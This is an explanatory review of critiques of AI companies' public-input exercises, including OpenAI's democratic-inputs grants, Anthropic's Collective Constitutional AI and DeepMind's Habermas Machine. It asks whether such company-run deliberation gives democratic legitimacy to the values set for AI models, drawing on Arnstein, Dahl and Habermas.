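# Critiques of company-run deliberation as a source of democratic legitimacy for AI values

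## Early critiques of participation in machine learning, 2020–2022

Companies that build large AI models also decide how those models behave, including what they refuse to do, how they handle contested questions, and whose instructions take priority. Some write these decisions down in a rulebook, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. Since 2023, AI companies have also asked members of the public how their models should behave, and have described the answers as democratic input. Such exercises may well improve the rules, but critics dispute whether they strengthen a company's claim to set them.

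Legitimacy, in this sense, is the right to make a decision for others. Someone without that right may still decide well. Political philosophers draw a similar distinction for states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes the philosopher Philip Pettit's version, in which a state is just if the social order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can be one without the other. The sociologist Max Weber used the word differently, for people's belief that an authority is rightful. Surveys can measure this belief, or perceived legitimacy, but the belief can be mistaken, so a company could raise its perceived legitimacy without gaining any legitimacy.

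Deliberation means deciding by exchanging reasons that participants can question and revise, rather than by adding up votes or ratings. A minipublic is a small group, chosen by lot to resemble a population, that deliberates on its behalf. Its members hear from experts, talk in small groups with a trained facilitator, and end with a recommendation, whereas an opinion poll collects the views people already hold. This format doesn't determine who picks the question or whether the sponsor has to act on the recommendation. Farrell, Curato and colleagues (2019), writing mainly about government-sponsored exercises in *Deliberative Mini-Publics*, report that scholars disagree on whether the results should bind anyone, and warn that a sponsor can pick out the recommendations it likes and ignore the rest.

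### Consultation and the spread of a product

The main objections are older than the companies' exercises. In 2020 the organisers of a machine learning workshop called for systems that were more democratic, cooperative and participatory. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) called the goal honourable but warned against "participation-washing", which is presenting weak, extractive or predetermined involvement as real participation. They had seen it in international development, where powerful agencies manufactured the consent of local communities, and in urban planning, where stakeholder meetings often lent respectability to unjust plans. Two years later, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) published a version under the same title that kept the argument and added examples. They sort participation into work, consultation and justice.

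Participation as work is the labour that machine learning needs from people who may not know they are taking part. To make ImageNet, a picture collection used in much of the development of deep learning, researchers scraped millions of photographs from the web and had workers label them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Sloane and colleagues propose asking such people for consent, letting them opt out, and paying those who stay. An example they added in 2022 suggests that these steps may achieve little on their own. Google sent contractors into the streets to photograph the faces of people from minority groups, who signed a consent form and received nominal rewards. They lacked power over the terms, and often did not have full information about them.

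In participation as consultation, designers run a short project, ask stakeholders for their views at some stage, and move on. Some cities require such workshops before they grant planning permission, and the workshops can turn into performances in which the experts ignore what residents tell them. The remedy is to design each consultation for its setting, check that it gathers the right information from the right people, and document the process so that others can learn from it. Most public-input exercises are of this type.

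Participation as justice involves longer partnerships with people a technology may harm, or outright resistance by them. A tenants' association in Brooklyn, for example, fought its landlord's plan for facial recognition and won. Sloane and colleagues ask that such participation be genuine and long-term, with knowledge shared, but they doubt that companies can offer it and write that design justice is almost an oxymoron in a corporate setting.

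Their argument about scale, already in the 2020 preprint, bears most directly on AI values. Participation depends on context. Residents are worth consulting about a street because they know that street. A machine learning business, though, makes its money by selling its product beyond the original context. To "scale" a product is to sell it in new places and for new uses without costs rising in proportion, and part of the promise of machine learning is that patterns from one finite dataset will hold elsewhere. Often they hold badly, and someone, usually the user, has to supply new data or put up with the errors. The company could consult the new users instead, but that is expensive. A cost-benefit calculation may favour consultation early in development, but the plan for later stages is growth without extra cost. So the influence of the people consulted at the start is diluted as the product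 spreads to new settings.

Much of this argument is about budgets. Sloane and colleagues more or less concede this when they allow that a product could spread and still rest on meaningful partnerships if its maker set money aside for new participation along the way. The argument therefore shows that a company has a continuing reason to stop consulting, but not that participation must fail. The 2022 version makes a stronger claim, that participation is "necessarily extractive" at the level of machine learning design, development and deployment. Sloane and colleagues do little to support this claim, and it fits poorly with their own advice on how to do participation properly.

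Their point about distance is stronger when applied to legitimacy. Suppose a company consults a thousand people in one country and then sells its model in a hundred countries. The rules may suit people in the other countries well; a rule against deceiving users probably transfers better than the layout of a hospital form. But the company never consulted those people. Even if the original thousand could give the company a right over their own affairs, it is hard to see how they could give it one over other people's.

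Later writers think the difficulty is worse for general-purpose models. Bondre, writing for an institute at the Technical University of Munich, summarises 2024 work by Harini Suresh and colleagues on foundation models, the large general models that others adapt for particular uses. Communities have little meaningful influence over such a model because its developers build it for broad use and have little incentive to share control. Adapting the finished model to a community's needs is of limited help, since the adapted model can keep the original's biases. One way to match the scale of the product is to consult a random sample of the general public across many countries. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, grants that such exercises are impressively large, but finds that they tend to produce highly abstract input and risk letting people with little at stake drown out those a system affects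 most.

### Power and private conveners

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), presented at the same conference as the final version of Sloane's paper, examined the history of participation, including its use in colonial rule. In the 1920s British administrators governed colonies in tropical Africa under a system called the Dual Mandate. They enforced colonial rules through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from this appearance of participation. The parallel with an AI company is loose, since colonial governments had soldiers and people can stop using a chatbot. Still, the precedent is enough reason not to infer legitimacy from participation alone, because rulers can visibly involve people in a system without gaining any right to rule them.

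Birhane and colleagues take their account of power from Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969), which remains the standard reference on the subject. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much citizens can determine the result. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation at all. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are forms of tokenism. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are degrees of real power. Under consultation, people may speak but have no assurance that anyone will heed them. Under placation, they may advise, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. A company that asks the public for views but keeps the final decision is on one of those two rungs.

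Arnstein's cases explain why she was so critical of the middle of the ladder. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women answered without knowing what else was possible and assumed that a small request had the best chance. Arnstein suggests that they might not have ranked playgrounds so high had they known that free health insurance was an option. This is agenda control, the power to choose which questions people are asked and which answers they can give, and it can operate even when the answers are counted honestly. Of the first 75 cities in the programme, only about fifteen had come to share significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the change. Arnstein concluded that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process".

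Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification, since neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc and a real ladder might have 150 rungs. Her ladder also measures how much power participants hold, and an unrepresentative group could hold a great deal of power without any right to it. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that city councils already represented the community, and Arnstein countered with the neglect of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor district of New York with 450,000 people and one high school. She expected big business to face demands for participation next, but companies cannot use Moynihan's defence because, unlike elected councils, their managers are not elected to govern anyone, including their users.

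Birhane and colleagues then ask who benefits from participation in AI, using three cases.

Masakhane is an online community of more than 400 people in over 20 countries who build machine translation for African languages that researchers had neglected. Participants chose their own roles and voted on meeting agendas, which put them near the top of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. Their work produced 46 translation benchmarks, including tests from English into 39 African languages. But a company with enough computing power could use the open data to improve its own products and give nothing back, so the speakers of these languages might not be the main beneficiaries.

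The Māori project Te Hiku responded to that danger by refusing to share its data. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, enough to build a speech recogniser. The community then adopted data sovereignty protocols to keep the recordings from outside companies, and insisted that Māori people build any tools that used them and be the first to benefit. It could set these terms because the companies wanted the recordings, whereas a member of the public who answers a questionnaire about a chatbot's values has no comparable leverage over the company.

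The Data Cards Playbook is a set of activities and templates that teams use to document a dataset for a wider range of people. Participants get fixed roles and clear tasks. The documentation improves, and trust may improve with it, but participants have little or no room to question the purpose of the system. The improvements first benefit whoever is building the system, whatever its purpose. For example, someone could use a well-documented dataset to build a better tool for targeting refugees.

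Birhane and colleagues argue that citizens in a democracy have a right to determine the practices that govern their lives, that decision-makers answer to them, and that authority ultimately rests with them. They conclude that some decisions, values and norms belong with democratic institutions and laws, and that matters of significant public concern, such as the coercive enforcement of law, require stronger forms of validation. Exercises run by companies or other private bodies, they write, "cannot stand in for democratic politics". They add that replacing it should not be a goal of participatory AI, and that nobody should think participatory AI fills that role.

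The argument is about accountability. People join a public-input exercise by invitation, and they can neither remove the company's managers nor repeal its rules. The objection is only to using such exercises as a substitute for democratic decision-making. A company may still consult the public, and the argument leaves open who should set a model's values where no legislature has acted. It also depends on a premise that Birhane and colleagues do not defend, that a model's values are a matter of significant public concern. This seems at least plausible for a model that answers medical and political questions for a large public, though someone who thinks of a chatbot as an ordinary consumer product will not accept it.

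### Evidence from practice

Both papers rely on argument and selected cases. Neither Sloane and colleagues nor Birhane and colleagues measured how often consultation loses influence as a product grows, or compared projects that shared power with projects that did not. Birhane and colleagues add that the benefits of participation, such as a sense of empowerment, are gradual and hard to quantify. This is a fair objection to crude cost-benefit tests, but it also makes it hard to show that any particular exercise achieved nothing.

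The two papers are also mostly about designing datasets, translation tools and documentation, which is a different task from choosing the values of a general model. Young's account of the field helps explain this gap. She traces participatory AI to community-based research, the workplace design methods of 1970s Scandinavia, and deliberative democracy. Legitimacy is the main question only in the deliberative tradition, and Sloane and colleagues come mainly from the design tradition. Their points about cost and distance apply fairly easily to company rulebooks. Their remedy of paying people for their labour does not, because being paid well may not give participants any more say.

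Despite these criticisms, Birhane and colleagues say that participation should keep growing as a part of AI development and as a means to empower marginalized communities. Six of the seven worked at Google or DeepMind, and Abeba Birhane, the seventh, did the work as a DeepMind intern. Their employment may have made them more favorable to participation in general, but it also makes their claim that private exercises cannot replace democratic politics harder to dismiss as hostility to the industry.

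In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) collected 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. They coded each paper for who took part, why and how they did so, and what they could influence. They also interviewed 12 of the researchers behind the papers.

| What happened in the 80 projects | Number |
|---|---|
| The project aimed to improve the user experience | 80 |
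| The project aimed to fit AI to stakeholders' preferences and values | 52 |
| Stakeholders helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Stakeholders had input on the model, such as its features or objectives | 8 |
| Stakeholders could rule out AI as a solution | 0 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Community members stayed involved throughout the project | 3 |

Researchers in 68 projects used methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play to learn people's preferences or values, and 57 of those projects engaged with people only once. This is close to what Sloane and colleagues had described as consultation. Delgado and colleagues recognise that the count of zero calls for some caution, because every project in the sample was an AI project from the start. If a community talked its researchers out of using AI, the result would probably not be published as a paper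 on AI design. The sample also consists of published research, largely from computing conferences, so it indicates what researchers usually mean by participation, but not how a company's own exercise would go.

According to the interviews, some teams trained a model on people's stated preferences and used it to vote on their behalf instead of asking them again, a practice the earlier critics had hardly discussed. One researcher building a system to allocate resources found that participants' priorities shifted while they were answering. People who at first wanted resources near their own homes began to wonder whether poverty rates should count as well. Deliberation is supposed to allow this sort of change, and a model trained on the earlier answers would have missed it.

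Several interviewees defended limited participation as better than none. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one admitted. Delgado and colleagues reply that limited participation can be worse than none if it exploits participants, entrenches those who already hold power, or replaces something more meaningful. The interviews cannot settle the disagreement because they included only people who had run the projects, not stakeholders who had taken part.

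## The first company exercises and control of their questions, 2023–2024

Most of the projects that the early critics examined built datasets, translation tools and other systems for particular tasks. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic each asked outsiders what rules a general-purpose chatbot should follow, which bears more directly on legitimacy.

### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test a democratic process for choosing the rules of AI behaviour. Its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), defined this as a process in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and decide on an outcome in a transparent way. Each team had to test a prototype with at least 500 participants and publish its findings by 20 October.

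OpenAI suggested eight policy questions, including how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes, when it should give medical, financial or legal advice, whether it should offer emotional support, and whom an image generator should draw when asked for "a CEO". Teams could also write their own questions, but the grants covered only model behaviour. OpenAI said it set this limit because it could change a model as the participants recommended and compare it with the original. It acknowledged that a democratic process could also address economic impact and the distribution of benefits, but left both out of the programme.

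OpenAI wrote that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions", though it hoped the tools would inform later decisions more directly. It described the programme as a complement to government regulation, listed participation-washing among the dangers, and told applicants that their answers mattered less than improvements to the process. These are the terms of a research grant, and research does not usually bind its funder. But OpenAI also presented the programme as a step towards democratic oversight of superintelligence, which is a reason to judge it by a stricter standard.

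Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) summarises what the ten winners learned. Many found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that participants they recruited online were more optimistic about AI. One team, Collective Dialogues, reported that every guideline its US participants produced, including one on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. The same team repeatedly encountered a small group who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and who lost every majority vote on this.

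OpenAI promised to create a "Collective Alignment" team that would build a system for collecting public input on model behaviour and encoding it into the company's models, and would pilot the winners' prototypes. OpenAI had formed the team by April 2024. The promise covered only model behaviour and did not specify when the company would have to follow the input.

### Anthropic's public constitution

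Anthropic went further and trained a model on what the public had written. Its training method, Constitutional AI, relies on a written list of principles. For each prompt in a database, a grader model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from these choices. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's list of 58 principles, which was far shorter than the constitution the company published in 2026. In October 2023 the company announced *Collective Constitutional AI*, an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans drafted an alternative list. Its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), had already been testing ways to gather public input on AI and called the experiment a pilot.

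The research paper by Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes the procedure. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching by race. Two screening questions limited the sample to people who had read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in unscreened pilots had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that this filter would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But about two in five had not, and a chatbot's rules affect those people too once they start using it.

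Participants visited a website that asked them to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The site ran on Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and write new ones for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements. They based seven directly on Anthropic's constitution and wrote the rest to cover a range of views, from protecting free speech even when the content may offend to putting the needs of marginalised communities first. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 votes each.

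Participants in Anthropic's exercise did not discuss the statements with one another. Anthropic called it an "online deliberation process", but it was closer to a poll in which respondents could write some of the questions. Huang and colleagues list deliberation between participants as a possible improvement.

CIP moderated the statements alone, using criteria fixed in advance. It removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, and those about what the product could do rather than what values it should have. Where possible, it reworded a statement instead of deleting it. The removed statements included one that would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI, and "The AI should report illegal activity", which the organisers thought the model had no means of doing. CIP removed about three-quarters of the statements, leaving 275.

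To choose among these, software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree with it:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

The researchers selected statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's constitution, because they worried that training might fail on a very different document. The cut-off was 0.723, slightly above the median score of 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements fell below it. The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, so that, for example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

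*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the experiment promising but describes it as "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring protected minorities somewhat more than simple majority rule would. Neither probability can exceed 1, so a statement needed at least 72% support in both groups, and the larger group, with roughly 65% of the participants, could not impose a principle that the smaller one opposed. People who disagreed with most of their own group had no such protection. The rule also excluded questions on which the groups split. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were dropped, so the public constitution did not settle which should take priority.

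Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored nearly the same on tests of language understanding (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a common test, a difference that Anthropic called clear but small. Human raters slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave a long explanation of why it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The researchers had designed some prompts to bring out such differences, however, and they had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

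Anthropic also reported a "roughly 50% overlap in concepts and values" between the public constitution and its own. This figure compares the topics of the two documents and does not measure how far the public agrees with Anthropic. The researchers gave each principle a one- or two-word tag, such as "objectivity", looked for matches, and settled doubtful cases by consensus. For example, they counted a public principle against sexual harassment as a match for one of Anthropic's against harassing responses. The participants never voted on Anthropic's full list, so they might have endorsed many of its unmatched principles. A match also does not show that the public would give a principle the same weight, since the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The seven opening statements from Anthropic's constitution may have raised the overlap a little, though Huang and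 colleagues think they made no material difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

### Control of the agenda

Arnstein's playground surveys had already shown how people's answers depend on the options they know about. In the early 1960s, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a more deliberate version of the problem. They argued that a person or group can exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up at all, and that researchers who looked only at who won open disputes were missing this second "face" of power. *Agenda Democracy* (Carpenter 2023) quotes their description of A confining public debate to issues that are "comparatively innocuous to A".

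Robert Dahl, the main target of that critique, later made control of the agenda one of five criteria for a democratic process. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) imagines an association in which every member can speak, learn about the issues and cast an equal vote. But members can vote only on matters put forward by an executive committee, and only the largest property owners can sit on it. The owners don't need to rig votes because they can keep proposals that would hurt them off the agenda. Dahl concludes that the members must control what goes on the agenda.

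An invented example shows how this could happen in a public-input exercise. Suppose that of 100 people, 80 want limits on advertising in a chatbot and 60 want the chatbot to be politically neutral. The company already plans to make it neutral and also hopes to sell advertising. It asks only about neutrality and reports that 60% of the public backs its policy. The report is truthful and the sample may be representative, but the report omits the more popular demand. An auditor who checked every vote would find nothing wrong, because the company never asked about advertising.

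Dahl was writing about associations that govern their own members. A company could object that its users are customers, who can go elsewhere, and that it owes them no control over its agenda. That may be true, but a company that makes this argument can hardly call its consultation democratic.

### What the companies left out

Henry Farrell, a political scientist (not the Farrell of *Deliberative Mini-Publics*), criticised OpenAI's call along these lines in *There's a model for democratizing AI*, a November 2023 post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter. In his view, OpenAI wanted to hand over only the awkward questions it would rather not answer itself, and only if they did not interfere with its profits. He summed up the request as "democracy, only without the politics". About two years later, in another post on the newsletter, *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he wrote that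 the call had avoided the questions of who decides on the release of new versions and who gets the money.

Farrell prefers a model in which organised groups bargain over their interests. After months of strikes, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had just reached a deal with the film studios, which had wanted permanent rights to AI likenesses of actors. The studios gave way, and the union won its members a chance to share in the technology's profits. A minipublic cannot bargain like this because, as Farrell points out, the wider public has not authorised it to act, it does not report back, and its members have probably dispersed before anyone can complain about their decisions. He accepts that many people who work on these exercises are sincere and that the grants may produce useful research.

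Farrell is right about release decisions. OpenAI wrote in the same call that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but none of the questions it suggested were about deployment. He is less convincing in treating the listed questions as harmless to profits, because strict limits on personalisation, emotional support or medical advice could drive many users away from a chatbot. Unions are also an awkward model for settling a chatbot's values. The actors had leverage because they could withhold work that the studios needed. People who disagree about how a chatbot should discuss religion have conflicting interests and no work to withhold.

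Democracy Technologies' 2023 opinion piece *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* is mainly about who convenes the process. It compares OpenAI to an oil company that pays for a public process on how to regulate oil. Even if the company stays out of the discussions, someone has to choose the questions, and OpenAI's list omitted the subjects on which it faced the most criticism, such as transparency, copyright in training data, and use of resources. The piece argues that parliaments and governments should set rules for the whole industry, and that company experiments would be more credible if they dealt with internal matters, such as whether to outsource the labelling of toxic content to cheap labour in Kenya.

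These two points are in slight tension. If copyright is a matter for parliaments, OpenAI had a good reason not to put it to its own panel. The labelling question is harder for the company to avoid, because outsourcing is entirely its own decision and the public is well able to judge it.

Defenders of the exercises can reply that neither agenda was closed. OpenAI let teams write their own questions, and participants wrote most of the statements in Anthropic's exercise. In the invented example, someone could have typed that the chatbot should not promote products. This is an advantage over an ordinary questionnaire, but Anthropic's selection rule would still have been an obstacle, because a statement with 80% support in each group scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is below the cut-off. The companies also still chose the subject. Participants were asked for principles for the chatbot's behaviour,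 and the moderators were looking for these, so a proposal that the company carry no advertising at all, or delay a release, would not have fit.

A first experiment need not settle everything, and OpenAI called its programme a first step. Huang and colleagues state that their method does not cover organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm if it distracted people from them. These are good reasons to keep a pilot narrow, but they become weaker each time a company repeats the exercise without widening it. In 2025 the Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own deliberative process, complained that OpenAI's programme looked like market research and was disconnected from decisions about what to release. It also thought that statements such as "AI should be more convenient" showed how little the organisers of the Anthropic exercise had explained to participants.

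### How much power changed hands

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to track whether later exercises go further. Its Democracy Levels framework, inspired by the autonomy levels for self-driving cars, grades how much decision-making power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. A company can be at one level for its rulebook and another for its release decisions.

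| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation decides alone |
| 1 | A democratic process informs the organisation, which chooses when to hold it and what it is about |
| 2 | The process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it in a way fixed beforehand |
| 3 | The decision is binding, provided it is feasible and within the remit |
| 4 | Binding processes start automatically when a condition fixed beforehand is met |
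| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes |

Ovadya and colleagues say Anthropic's exercise was arguably a move from level 0 to level 1. It informed the development of a research model, and Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. The exercise could have reached level 2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the statements. A binding commitment to adopt the result could have taken it to level 3.

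The paper mentions OpenAI's programme as an early example but does not grade it. By the paper's definitions, the programme cannot be above level 1, because OpenAI chose when to start it, set its scope, and kept every decision for itself. It may not have fully reached level 1, since OpenAI did not commit to using the teams' findings for any particular rule.

The scale also shows that a company can be bound by the result of a public vote and still control which questions are asked. The company in the invented example could make the vote on neutrality binding, which would put it at level 3, and still never ask about advertising. It would keep the choice of when to ask until level 4. At level 5, democratic bodies control how and when the public decides, but only within the domain the company has agreed to hand over.

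A high level on Ovadya and colleagues' scale does not make a process legitimate. They place Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, although Meta did not design the board to be democratically representative. They assess qualities such as representation and deliberation separately, and warn that an organisation moving up the levels with a poor process may bind itself to a bad decision.

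They respond to critics who expect more from early exercises by arguing that looking for improvements on the status quo is often more helpful than holding companies to a "platonic ideal". But they think the moral case for handing over power is stronger when a decision substantially affects outsiders who cannot easily opt out. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, and the structures and incentives of influential AI companies. Neither subject was on OpenAI's list of questions or within the scope of Anthropic's exercise.

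## Whether Habermas's theory supports company-run deliberation

AI companies often call their exercises deliberative without saying which theory of deliberation they mean. Google DeepMind's researchers were more explicit in 2024, when they published an AI mediator for group discussions and named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas died in March 2026 and, according to *Habermas's Case for Democracy*, will perhaps be remembered most as a theorist of the public sphere, the space in which citizens discuss common affairs. Although the machine dealt with British politics rather than the values of AI models, its designers claimed Habermas's authority for a procedure that a company had built, so it is a good test of whether his theory supports such claims.

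### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. People worked online in groups of about five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many group statements from these opinions, a second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predictions as in a ranked-choice election. The members then ranked the leading drafts themselves, wrote private criticisms of the winner, and ranked a set of revised statements. Each question took about 15 minutes, and the members never addressed one another.

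To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to mediate, gave them some training, and offered a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so this is weak evidence of how the machine compares with professionals. In other experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the first one about two-thirds of the time. Minority views made up 29% of opinions on average, and the revised statements gave them a weight of about 36%, so the machine did not simply write for the majority.

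Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so an 80–20 split scores 60. This score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When 372 other people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, their agreement did not change. The researchers then ran three one-hour sessions with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly would normally hear. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For instance, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

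Participants said how much they personally agreed with each statement, and some changed their own positions, so the machine did more than write pleasant summaries. But people can agree on a statement and still disagree about what to do. For example, people divided over the minimum wage might all endorse a statement that pay should allow a decent life without ruining small firms, yet still want different minimum wages. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement could help whoever has to decide, but it does not give them the right to decide.

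### What Habermas requires

Habermas set out his theory of democracy in *Between Facts and Norms*, first published in German in 1992. Its basic principle is that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. The fact that 72% of them agree now does not show that all of them could agree after a proper discussion. Habermas (1998) criticises Kant for assuming that each of us can imagine everyone else's situation, and argues that people have to test a norm together, each from their own understanding of themselves and the world. A company's staff therefore cannot settle whether a norm is valid by asking themselves what everybody would accept. Using a model to predict what people would accept has the same problem, although DeepMind's participants could at least correct the predictions by voting.

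Landemore, in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, summarises the conditions of such a discourse. It is public, includes everyone on equal terms, and is free from internal and external pressure. Each person has the same chance to speak, introduce topics, and make or criticise proposals. Only the better argument should persuade anyone. Participants aim at agreement but have to finish with a majority vote. They may discuss any matter that rules could settle in the equal interest of all.

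Habermas also distinguishes communicative action from strategic action. In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding by making claims that others are free to reject and being ready to give reasons for them. In strategic action, they try to influence others to get what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports much criticism of the details. For example, strategic actors need not be selfish, and most commentators think Habermas failed to prove that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones. The distinction is still useful here because a company might consult the public to find out which rules people can justify to each other, or to head off complaints and regulation. It may well have both motives, and participants have little way to tell which will prevail.

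Habermas divides democratic politics into two tracks. In the informal track, people argue in associations, in the media and among friends. Nobody is in charge of this debate, and it raises problems and ideas that officials might have missed. In the formal track, parliaments, courts and agencies deliberate under rules and make binding decisions. Parties, the media and public opinion carry ideas from one track to the other. Scheuerman considers this a conservative turn in Habermas's thought, because civil society has only an indirect influence on the institutions that decide.

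A typical public-input exercise compares with these conditions as follows.

| Condition | What a typical exercise offers | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected is included | A sample, often from one country | Partly at best |
| Equal voice | The same votes or speaking time for each participant | Largely, among those invited |
| No coercion | Volunteers who can leave | Yes |
| Freedom to raise any topic | New proposals, within the company's chosen subject | Partly |
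| Exchange of reasons | Mostly votes, ratings and separate comments | Rarely |
| Aim of reaching understanding | Often sincere participants, and a sponsor with commercial interests | Unclear |
| Influence on a body that makes binding law | Advice to the company | No |

A company could fix some of these problems by adding small-group discussion, recruiting in more countries and letting participants choose the subject. These changes would not give the discussion influence on lawmaking, because its results would still go to managers whom the participants did not elect and cannot remove.

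### The case against the machine

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) compares DeepMind's Habermas Machine with Habermas's own writings. The machine's designers credit him with the view that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Palomo Hernández replies that Habermas asks participants to be open to agreement but does not require them to reach it, and that in 2022 he described consensus as "unattainable". On this reading, a discussion can be good even if it ends in disagreement, but DeepMind judged its machine largely by how much agreement it produced.

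Palomo Hernández also objects to how the questions were chosen. A language model generated them from examples the designers had written, and the designers then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. For Habermas, participants should be able to challenge anything, including the procedure itself. Palomo Hernández concedes that the machine could work equally well on questions chosen by the participants, so his objection applies more to the experiment than to the software. He is less persuasive when he argues that the machine's final statement ends the discussion, because the statements were not binding and a group could have reopened any of them.

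His main objection is that the participants only write opinions and rate statements, alone and in private, so they never defend a view to anyone who disagrees. Henrik Skaug Sætra makes the same point in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, comparing the participants to people in isolated pods. Sætra adds that the experiments did not measure whether people came to trust, respect or better understand their opponents.

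I think a defender can partly answer this. Mediators often meet the parties separately, and DeepMind's participants responded to a text that drew on other people's reasons, whereas those who read each other's opinions directly did not converge. But convergence is the wrong test if what matters is how people changed their minds. A participant could criticise the machine's statement but could not ask the person behind an argument what they meant, or learn that the argument rested on a mistake. The exercise therefore falls some way short of deliberation, and most company exercises offer even less, because participants see only votes and isolated statements.

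One reply is that no parliament meets Habermas's ideal either. Lobbyists have more than an equal voice, and members follow their party regardless of the better argument. If parliaments remain legitimate despite these failings, it seems unfair to hold a company's first experiments to a higher standard. However, Habermas's 2022 article describes the theory's task as reconstructing norms already present in democratic practice since the revolutions of the late eighteenth century, rather than drawing up an ideal from outside. A parliament that shuts people out violates principles its own constitution commits it to, and voters can punish it. Habermas (2006) lists inclusive suffrage, competition between parties, and majority decisions in representative bodies among the institutions of such a democracy. A company offers its users no equivalent of these institutions, so its shortcomings differ in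 kind from a parliament's.

A more modest defence is that company-run deliberation could contribute to the informal track without the company claiming to legislate. The company could publish what a panel recommended and why, and journalists, campaigners and legislators could use it as they wished. Habermas's theory seems to allow this, though a panel convened by a company on a question it chose is far from the spontaneous debate he had in mind. The defence runs into difficulty if the company treats the recommendations as authority for its own rules, because the company would then be the formal track as well.

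Habermas may offer companies a simpler defence. As Landemore explains, he rejected the idea that public deliberation should be a model for every social institution, and confined it to the constitutional political system. A company can therefore set its chatbot's rules within laws passed by a legislature, much as a newspaper sets its editorial line. This gives the company some right to decide, but that right comes from the law and doesn't depend on consulting anyone.

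### Deliberation and mass participation

Even a company that wanted everyone affected to deliberate would face a problem that democracies have not solved either. Landemore puts the limit for good deliberation somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people. In a larger group, a few have to deliberate for the rest, so most people have no part in the discussion that is supposed to make the rules legitimate. Mass voting includes many more people but doesn't require them to give reasons.

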